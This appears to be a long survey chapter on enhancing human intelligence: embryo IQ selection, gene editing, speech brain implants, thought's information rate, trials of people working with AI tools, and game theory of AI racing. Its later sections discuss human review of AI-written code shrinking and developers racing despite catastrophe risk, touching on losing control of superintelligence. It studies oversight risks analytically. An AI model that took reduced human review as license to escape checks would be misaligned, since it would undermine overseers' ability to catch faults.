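The restriction to direct effects matters because parents who carry variants linked to schooling also tend to bring up their children differently, and a score picks up both influences when geneticists compare people from different families. All the embryos of one couple would grow up in the same home, so only the direct part helps to choose between them. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) used the DNA of about three million people to build a score that predicted 12–16% of the variance in years of schooling. Direct effects accounted for only about half the strength of the association. Because the predicted variance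 is proportional to the square of that strength, only about a quarter of it, or 3–4% of the total variance, would be useful for choosing among siblings. Schooling isn't IQ, and scores for test performance seem to lose less when only direct effects are counted.

Companies now sell IQ predictions for embryos. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos, and that its managers talked of a gain of more than six IQ points. The more embryos there are to choose from, the less accurate the predictor has to be to produce such a gain. A gain of six points requires an R² of about 0.13 with ten embryos, but only 0.05 with a hundred. Few couples get even ten healthy embryos from one round of IVF.

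Two more firms, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began offering IQ predictions publicly in 2025. Herasight's researchers report a correlation of about 0.4 between their score and general ability, and say that it holds up when they compare siblings. That means an R² of 0.16 and a gain of about 6.5 IQ points from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos, which is well above Karavani's estimate but less than the gain from two good years of school. Nobody can check this on the selected children yet, because they are too young for their test scores to predict adult IQ well.

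The real gain is smaller than the formula implies, because the best embryo may fail to implant and parents who also select against disease have to give up some of the IQ gain. Scores based mostly on people of European ancestry are less accurate for everyone else. The gain would also come late, since a child selected as an embryo in 2026 would be born in 2027 and could hardly start research before the late 2040s.

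Shulman and Bostrom also considered how to get much larger gains without waiting for each generation to grow up. Scientists would turn stem cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from these, and repeat. They estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points, though diminishing returns would probably lower the figure. Biologists have bred mice from eggs made out of stem cells, but nobody has had a child this way. The resulting embryos would also be far outside the range of the people whose DNA was used to create the scores, so small errors in the estimated effects could add up over the rounds. The child would still need two decades to grow up.

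### Editing genes

Editing could in principle go beyond selection, since it isn't limited to the variants the parents have. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, trying to disable a single gene to make them resistant to HIV. His changes didn't match the natural variant known to protect people, and the girls seem to carry a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

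Editing DNA to raise intelligence is much harder than editing one gene. A common variant typically shifts IQ by a fraction of a point, so a large gain would take hundreds of edits, each of which could damage DNA elsewhere. Scientists also often don't know which variants to change. Editing requires finding the variant responsible, while a genetic score can use a nearby marker that has no effect itself, because an embryo usually inherits both together.

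Only adults could benefit quickly, and gene editing has made medical progress in treating people already born. British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. Doctors remove the patient's blood stem cells, edit them and put them back. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by delivering a gene editor made specially for him to his liver.

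The brain is much harder to reach. A gene editor would have to get into a large share of its billions of neurons, and many of the relevant variants may act while the brain is developing, in which case changing them in an adult would achieve little. No clinical trial has tested whether gene editing can raise intelligence.

### Implants that restore speech

An electrode in the brain picks up the electrical activity of nearby neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and the Connexus device from its competitor Paradromics has more than 400, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*. The article describes the first participant in the Connexus speech trial, a 68-year-old woman with a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. When she tries to make a "p" sound, neurons in the speech area of her motor cortex produce a recognisable pattern even though she can't form the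 sound with her mouth. Software identifies the individual sounds and combines them into words and sentences, which a computer displays or speaks.

The software also guesses some of what the user is trying to say. *A Lost Voice Regained* describes the system that gave speech back to Casey Harrell, a man with the motor neurone disease ALS. The system first converts his brain activity into a sequence of sounds, then generates the 100 most likely sentences and uses a language model to help rank them. Some of the information in the final sentence therefore comes from what people usually say rather than from Harrell's brain.

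These systems have improved quickly. UCSF (2021) reported that a man with paralysis reached up to 18 words a minute. In 2023, Sean Metzger and colleagues reported a median of 78 words a minute for a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke. Her system had a vocabulary of about a thousand words and got roughly one word in four wrong.

Neuralink announced a result in a post on X on 28 October 2026. According to the Russian news report *«Телепатия»* (2026), one trial participant reached 75 words a minute within the first week, with a 5.8% error rate and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The company called this comparable to ordinary conversation but did not directly compare it with the speed of natural speech.

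| Participant | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with paralysis, 2021 | up to 18 | 25% | 50 |
| Person with ALS, 2023 | 62 | 24% | 125,000 |
| Woman after a stroke, 2023 | 78 | about 25% | about 1,000 |
| Casey Harrell, 2024 | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink participant, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) describes the Neuralink prototype as faster than other projects, but the 2023 figure of 78 words a minute was slightly higher. If the result holds up, Neuralink has combined its speed with few errors and a full vocabulary. The first four rows come from peer-reviewed research, and the last from a company's post about one person's first week. Harrell's results are better evidence that an implant keeps working. Researchers collected data in 84 sessions over 32 weeks, and he used the device for more than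 248 hours of conversation at his own pace, according to Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024).

It may take years for Neuralink to publish comparable evidence. DecenTrialz's *VOICE* lists six participants at a single site for Neuralink's speech trial, all with severe and irreversible speech impairment. The trial began in October 2025 and should end in October 2028, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256* gives October 2029 as the deadline for reporting results. One Neuralink participant has also used brain signals to make phone calls and give instructions to Grok, the AI system from Musk's AI company. The company has published no detailed data on the speed, accuracy or reliability of these prototypes, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026).

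Neuralink's other trials let people with paralysis control computers and robotic arms. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which summarises the company's publications, counts 21 participants in January 2026. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, with a letter assigned to each finger. The first patient's implant partly failed when its threads pulled back from the brain. After Neuralink made changes, the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 people. The company reports no serious harm caused by the device, and no health authority has approved it for general use.

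All of these trials restore abilities that illness or injury took away, such as Harrell's ability to talk to people. But a healthy person speaks at about 160 words a minute, twice the speed of Neuralink's participant. In January Neuralink was aiming for 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), which would still be a little slower than ordinary speech. None of the trials gave a healthy person an implant and measured whether they thought or worked better afterwards.

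### Ten bits a second

A speed in words per minute can be converted into bits per second. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. If a word takes six characters, counting the space, then 75 words a minute is 450 bits a minute, or 7.5 bits a second. The true figure is somewhat lower because of the errors.

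Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people do almost everything at around 10 bits a second. They count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time and ignore differences that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. At about one bit per character, that is about ten bits a second.

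A faster typing method might not help much, because people seem to take in information at a rate similar to typing. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one takes about 65 bits. A record holder memorised it in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, without needing to move quickly. The champion at memorising binary digits reached about 5 bits a second, and the champion at memorising a pack of cards about 18. The senses collect around a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister say nobody knows why so little of this gets through.

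Zheng and Meister call the feeling that thought runs far ahead of speech "the Musk illusion". People could think any one of many things in the next second, so they feel as if they could think them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second through an implant, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Musk disagrees, and in October 2026 he promised that Neuralink's output would far exceed the fastest speech or typing within a few years.

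The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Zheng and Meister's table includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages, but they calculate only 13 for a spoken presentation. The two speech figures differ partly because of method, since speech is more predictable, and so carries fewer bits, when the calculation takes more context into account.

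Measurements of cursor control vary too. Neuralink says that a healthy person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits a second and that one of its participants exceeded 10. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, which used a different test, people reached only 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second with a mouse and less than half a bit with a device worn without surgery. A claim that an implant has passed 10 bits a second therefore means little unless a healthy person has done the same task.

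The most serious objection to Zheng and Meister's limit comes from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. They argue that it applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of the information a person handles (reported in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Someone who stumbles, for example, corrects dozens of muscles without choosing to. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including such signals would give a vastly higher rate, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Directing an AI by thinking requires conscious thought, so the objection does little to support the case for merging with machines.

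Matt Angle calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each and ten updates a second, takes about 465 bits a second. This doesn't show that anyone chooses each position independently. Angle runs Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in implants, but he accepts that decisions are slow. He defends implants with many electrodes by arguing that a device may have to record a lot to find the few bits that matter, just as a traffic camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. He also thinks patients want to see and move for themselves, even when a spoken description or a robot would do the job.

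Before its human trials, Paradromics reported passing more than 200 bits a second through its device. The company played sounds to sheep and used their brain activity to identify which sounds they had heard. The test measures how much the device can read, and doesn't include the time a person would need to decide what to say. The company warns that developers can inflate such figures by letting the software wait for a long block of data, a delay that would make conversation impossible.

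Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes between an implant's capacity, the number of brain states that software can tell apart, and what a person means to express. A speech implant that reads more of the brain will also pick up words the user considered and rejected, or was only reading silently. The user then has to confirm what they meant, and people can't confirm things much faster than they think. Jiang expects real gains at first from fewer errors and less effort, followed by diminishing returns. He also points out that all the measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies on fixed tasks, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. An implant user who produced meaningful text well above the speed of speech would be good evidence of such a stream, but so far nobody has come close.

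Implants may still have some room to get faster. Xie and Alanwar give 238 words a minute as a normal reading speed for non-fiction. If a person could compose text through an implant as fast as they can read it, they would be about three times as fast as Neuralink's participant and 1.5 times as fast as ordinary speech. That would help someone dictating a report, but Shulman's point about thinking time still applies. The number of bits also doesn't measure their value, since choosing between two research projects takes one bit, the same as choosing between tea and coffee.

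### Writing to the brain

An implant that added knowledge or improved memory wouldn't depend on how fast people can express themselves, but there is less evidence for such implants. Zheng and Meister describe the electrode arrays that companies placed in blind people's eyes as a failure, since after decades of work the patients remained legally blind. A newer implant, PRIMA, has done better. In a trial published in 2025, 26 of the 32 people who completed a year could see significantly more detail on an eye chart. But they had lost their central vision to disease, and the sight they regained was much poorer than normal.

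Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) came closer to improving thought. They studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. They recorded the activity that accompanied successful recall, used it to calculate a pattern of stimulation for each patient, and applied that pattern while the patient memorised pictures. Recall was about 35% better than the patients' own recall without stimulation. The study was small. Epilepsy also often damages memory, so the stimulation may have repaired a problem that healthy people don't have.

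Jiang doubts that implants could ever load a complete physical skill. A pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, and people develop that fit by practising. He thinks stimulation might speed up practice, and he leaves open whether an implant could add purely factual knowledge.

Some investors are funding brain devices that healthy people might accept. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It aims to communicate with neurons using molecules and ultrasound, without pushing electrodes into brain tissue. This could remove the main reason for restricting implants to seriously ill people, but the company had no results in humans when it launched.

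## Experiments on people working with AI tools

AI assistants are the only kind of augmentation in mass use, and unlike implants, they have been tested in many controlled trials on healthy people doing professional work. Most of these trials measure whether the AI helps by comparing people who use it with people working unaided. To learn whether a person still improves on the AI's results, researchers also have to score the AI working alone.

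Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly, an AI 90%, and the two together 80%. The AI greatly improves the doctor's accuracy, but the AI alone would diagnose more patients correctly. Only the comparison with the AI alone can show whether augmented humans keep pace, because someone who copied every answer from the AI would also do much better than they would unaided.

### Does the person still add anything?

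*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever partner was better alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

That baseline is a little harsh, since someone choosing between a person and an AI may not know beforehand which is better. The experiments are also old, published between January 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them used systems weaker than GPT-4. And Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that a person and an AI can do together but that one of them can't do alone.

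The more lasting result is that the team beat both the person and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the team was 69% accurate, against 73% for the AI alone. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, and working with it raised their accuracy from 81% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

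If they are right, human-AI teams will lose their advantage at one task after another as AI improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a later synthesis, finds that people have repeatedly made results worse on decisions where the AI was already stronger, unless someone had designed the collaboration carefully. Few of the older experiments attempted such a design. In more than 95% of the teams, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Teams did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between options, but their gain over the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, could also have been due to chance.

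In principle, a person can help an AI that is much more accurate than they are. Suppose both estimate some quantity, neither is biased, and the person's typical error is k times the AI's. If r is the correlation between their errors, giving the person's estimate some weight improves on the AI alone whenever

r < 1/k.

If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's and twice as large, the person's estimate should get a weight of one fifth, which makes the combined error about 11% smaller than the AI's. Weighting both estimates equally makes the combined error about 12% larger than the AI's. If the person's errors are ten times as large, the best weight is 1%, and it reduces the error by about half a percent.

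Forecasters can use such weights directly. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weak forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' may add more to a group than a strong one who repeats what the others say. Rohan Alur and colleagues (2025) built an AI forecaster that was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, which reflect many people's bets. But a weighted combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone.

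Other forecasting experiments mostly test whether AI helps people. In one described in the survey, an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had told it to be overconfident, though the experiment doesn't show why. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 14 three-person teams that had an AI with 12 that didn't. Some participants adopted the AI's answer, some used it to check their own guess, and some reasoned back and forth with it. They chose these styles themselves, and their choices correlated with their abilities, so the experiment can't show that copying the best style would help anyone else.

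### Doctors

Medicine has the most trials that also scored the AI working alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The researchers suggested that the doctors gained little because they prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* later examined chat logs from two trials and found that no way of entering a case, from pasting all of it to typing short searches, was associated with higher scores.

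A second trial gave 92 doctors cases about how to treat and manage patients. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. The doctors who used GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a method meant to improve how doctors and AI work together. The doctor and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 doctors, scores rose from 75% to 82% when the doctor went first, and to 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results, or 90% according to its abstract. Its lead over the teams could have been chance, especially as its score came from only 30 answers. The method apparently closed most of the gap between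 doctors and the AI, but the study didn't show that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone. The transcripts also suggested that when doctors went first, their answers influenced the AI's supposedly independent assessment.

Doctors using a much stronger AI still scored below many AI systems working alone. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from real questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists, and they later used it in a randomised trial. In April 2026, 101 generalists each wrote plans for six patients, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI improved their plans, but those who used the chatbot sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out good advice it had given them.

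The doctors did contribute something. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of the chatbot's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors and the chatbot. But the researchers scored the chatbot on what it wrote in these short conversations, so the calculation doesn't show that the combined plans would beat the best AI given the whole case and a good prompt. AI systems can also supply a second opinion. Teams of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work, as long as a strong model did the final review. As such teams improve, a doctor will have to contribute more than another AI would.

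*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google, 2026) found a larger benefit for doctors. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 invented patients, then revised them after seeing an AI's recommendation. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, and from 30.2% to 60.4% on specialist cases. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look, since the doctors always wrote their own plan before seeing the AI's recommendation. On a larger sample of the same kind of cases, seven Google models working alone followed the guidelines between 71.6% and 83.1% of the time. This suggests the AI alone would have matched or beaten the assisted doctors, though the samples were different.

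These scores probably exaggerate the AI's lead as a clinician, because the scoring rewards complete plans and busy doctors write short ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Better plans may also do little for patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a trial in real clinics where AI improved treatment plans but didn't significantly reduce the number of treatments that failed within two weeks.

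### Courts, warehouses and research ideas

People did slightly better in a trial on debt collection. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 66 law students checked real files from Los Angeles, half of them with a tool built on GPT-4.1. The tool gave a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the passages it relied on.

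On average across the seven requirements, students alone were right 88% of the time, the tool alone 93% and students with the tool 94%. The assisted students were also about a quarter faster than the unaided students. They beat the tool on six of the seven requirements, but the differences were small and not statistically significant. They caught most of the tool's mistakes, but relied on some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students would have got right. The highlighted passages probably helped, because finding a date in a 55-page file takes much longer than confirming one the tool has found.

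| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Checking court files, Worledge and colleagues | 88% | 94% | 93% |

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a clearer success, in a task where people decided how much stock to order. In the team condition, a standard algorithm made a suggestion, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. People and the language model were also tested separately, each with the algorithm's suggestion, and the teams beat the better of the two by about 10%. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance differences in who took part. But everyone faced the same three sequences of demand and deliveries, so the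 advantage might not carry over to other products.

In the closest trial on research, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) asked experts in language technology to rate research ideas without knowing who had written them. The experts rated AI proposals as more novel than those of human experts, about 5.6 against 4.8 out of 10. When a person chose which of the AI's proposals to submit, the rating was only slightly higher, at 5.8. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of the human or AI ideas. The ratings of the AI ideas then fell much further than those of the human ideas, enough to reverse the order on several measures. Human researchers still had better ideas by that test, but the models were from 2024, and people also turned out to have difficulty judging ideas before anyone had tried them.

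### Chess teams

Chess shows how long a human partner can stay useful after a machine becomes stronger. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match of "advanced chess" in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers cancelled much of his advantage in calculating moves.

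In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov credited the win to how they worked with the computers, and people often cited it to argue that a good team of humans and computers would beat any computer alone.

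That advantage had become small by 2014. In a freestyle event that year, human-computer teams won 53 games against computers playing alone and lost 42. If the two sides were equally strong, chance would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. In a similar tournament in 2017, a computer playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third. The human partner seems to have stopped adding strength at tournament speed sometime between 2014 and 2017, nearly 20 years after Deep Blue. The dates are approximate because the competitions had different hardware and players.

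### Programmers and reviewers

The productivity studies of programmers don't test AI working alone, but they show what happens to an organisation when AI speeds up part of its work. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 developers in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence, including programming teams' reports that their productivity rises every week.

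METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both results were also consistent with a small slowdown. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks to avoid doing them without it. The trial was therefore likely to be missing the tasks where AI helped most.

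*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience.

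Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18% after adoption, neither statistically significant. The gain was much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, which may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, were slower with AI.

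The company's number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated AI review grew from 19% to 84%. Because there were so many more pull requests, people still commented on about two-thirds more of them than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

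This didn't seem to harm the company. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they didn't fix AI-written code unusually often in the weeks after it was added. Perhaps much of the human review had been unnecessary. The researchers warn, however, that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Control over AI also depends on who would have noticed a serious fault. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the changes and was doing a growing share of the checking.

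Work also piles up at stages other than review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads (summarised by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may have improved the releases, and some may have been wasted. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users for it, and this human share of the work limits the speed of the whole.

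A company could relieve the pressure by hiring more reviewers, but only if they catch mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was right, very experienced radiologists gave the correct answer 82% of the time and the least experienced 80%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 46% and 20%. All of them could see the image and were free to disagree, so giving people authority to overrule an AI doesn't ensure that they will use it when the AI is wrong. The law students did better with a tool that showed them its evidence, but reviewers may not be able to verify a large change to a program by checking one passage for a few seconds.

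### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers also need to keep their own skills, which regular use of AI might weaken. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI to point out possible growths. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

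Such a fall could cost lives, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused it. The study had no group of similar doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Patients in the later period might have had fewer growths. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. Even in later examinations with the AI, which normally helps doctors find more growths, they found them in only 25.3% of patients, so the patients or the working conditions may well have changed too. The study also doesn't show whether doctors had lost a skill or had merely become less attentive without the AI, or how quickly they might recover.

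Randomised trials give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower than them in a later exam that nobody could use it for. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

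Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in research for Anthropic, found something similar when 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who had AI scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, against 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster. AI users who asked for explanations as well as code tended to learn more.

These trials measured how much people learned, so they don't prove that experts lose what they already know. But they suggest that if a company lets AI do the work beginners used to learn from, it may have fewer experts able to check that work ten years later.

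### Longer projects, practised teams and the choice of goals

The trials of doctors and law students lasted hours at most, and many tasks took minutes. He and colleagues followed developers for more than two years, but no comparable company ran on AI alone. An experiment that gave the same several-week project to people, teams and an AI would be expensive. Given the time horizons measured in 2026, the AI alone would probably fail many such projects, so people might look much more useful there than in diagnosis.

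Most participants were also new to their tools. The law students had 80 minutes of training on the review itself, and the doctors in the GPT-5.4 trial barely talked to their AI. The software developers doubled their output only after about nine months of use, and the amateurs who won the 2005 chess tournament had worked out a careful method. Short trials may therefore underestimate what practised teams can do. But if the AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows nearly fivefold in those nine months, and some of what a team learned about the AI's weaknesses will be out of date by then.

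Nearly all of these experiments measure performance against a standard already chosen. Doctors' plans get points for following expert recommendations, and law students' answers count as correct if they match the annotators'. Deciding what the standard should be is a different task. While Worledge and colleagues were testing their tool, several Los Angeles judges were considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence in debt cases, even though it would mean more work for the court. An AI could help them predict the added work and the effect on defendants, but they couldn't use an accuracy score to decide how much protection a defendant who never comes to court ought to have.

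## Why rational actors may fail to restrain AI

People who can still overrule an AI system may decide not to, because stopping it would let a competitor get ahead. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can explain why even developers who understand the danger, and would all prefer to go more slowly, make this choice.

### The prisoner's dilemma

*The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) credits Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with discovering the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In an AI version, two developers (companies or states) each decide whether to race or hold back. The invented numbers below show how much a developer values each outcome, assuming for now that racing isn't dangerous.

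| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing might win the developer most of the market or a military lead, and if the rival races, racing at least keeps the developer from being left behind. Racing therefore "strictly dominates" holding back, in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Both developers race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help by itself, since each gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it.

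The economist James Miller applies similar reasoning to states in his book *Singularity Rising*. In a passage he posted in the online discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he expects rival nations to go "full throttle" once they know the stakes.

### Adding the risk of catastrophe

The dilemma changes if racing can destroy the racer. Suppose that when anyone races, catastrophe follows with probability p and everyone gets −10. Racing alone is then worth

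4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p.

This falls below 3, the value of mutual restraint, once p exceeds 1/14, or about 7%. Above that level, a developer that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

But if the developer expects its rival to race, it should still race. Racing together is worth 1 − 11p to each of them, while holding back alone is worth −10p, which is lower for any p below 1. The catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the developer joins the race, so it might as well compete for the gains available if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

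Above 7%, then, the two developers are in an assurance game, in which each benefits from restraint provided the other holds back too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing course alone.

Which of the two happens depends on trust. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

q > (1 − p) / 13p.

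| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| 10% | 2.6 | −0.1 | −1 | 69% |
| 20% | 1.2 | −1.2 | −2 | 31% |
| 50% | −3 | −4.5 | −5 | 8% |

Better evidence of danger could make restraint possible without making anyone less selfish. Developers who think the risk is 2% will race no matter how much they trust each other. If they come to believe it is 20%, moderate trust in each other is enough for them to hold back.

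Convincing only one developer of the danger isn't enough, because the less worried developer decides the outcome for both. Suppose one developer believes the risk is 2% and the other believes it is 20%. The first still prefers to race whatever the second does. The second knows this and expects a payoff of −1.2 from racing and −2 from holding back, so it races too, even though it thinks this probably makes a terrible mistake possible.

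### Larger prizes, more rivals and hidden projects

A developer will accept more danger for a larger payoff. If the payoff from racing alone is V instead of 4, a developer whose rival holds back does best to hold back too only when p exceeds (V − 3)/(V + 10). This threshold is 35% when V is 10 and 57% when V is 20.

The prize for building superintelligence first could be very large. Miller argued that the first nation with an obedient ultra-intelligent machine could immediately shut down its rivals' projects. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who could control a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, though he questioned whether it makes sense to speak of controlling one. Developers who expect to lose control have no prize to race for, so the most dangerous competitor may be one who is wrongly confident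 of keeping control.

Trust is harder with more rivals. At a 20% risk, a developer needs a 31% chance that nobody else races to justify holding back. If it has one rival, that rival has to be 31% likely to hold back. If rivals decide independently, each has to be about 75% likely to hold back when there are four of them, and about 88% likely when there are nine. This assumes that one racing rival does as much harm as several.

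Secrecy makes restraint harder still. A developer might be willing to hold back as long as its rivals do, but it can't follow that policy if it can't see what they are doing. Its rivals also know they could race without it noticing. Even honest developers may start secret projects as a precaution, and rumours about those projects would give others a reason to do the same.

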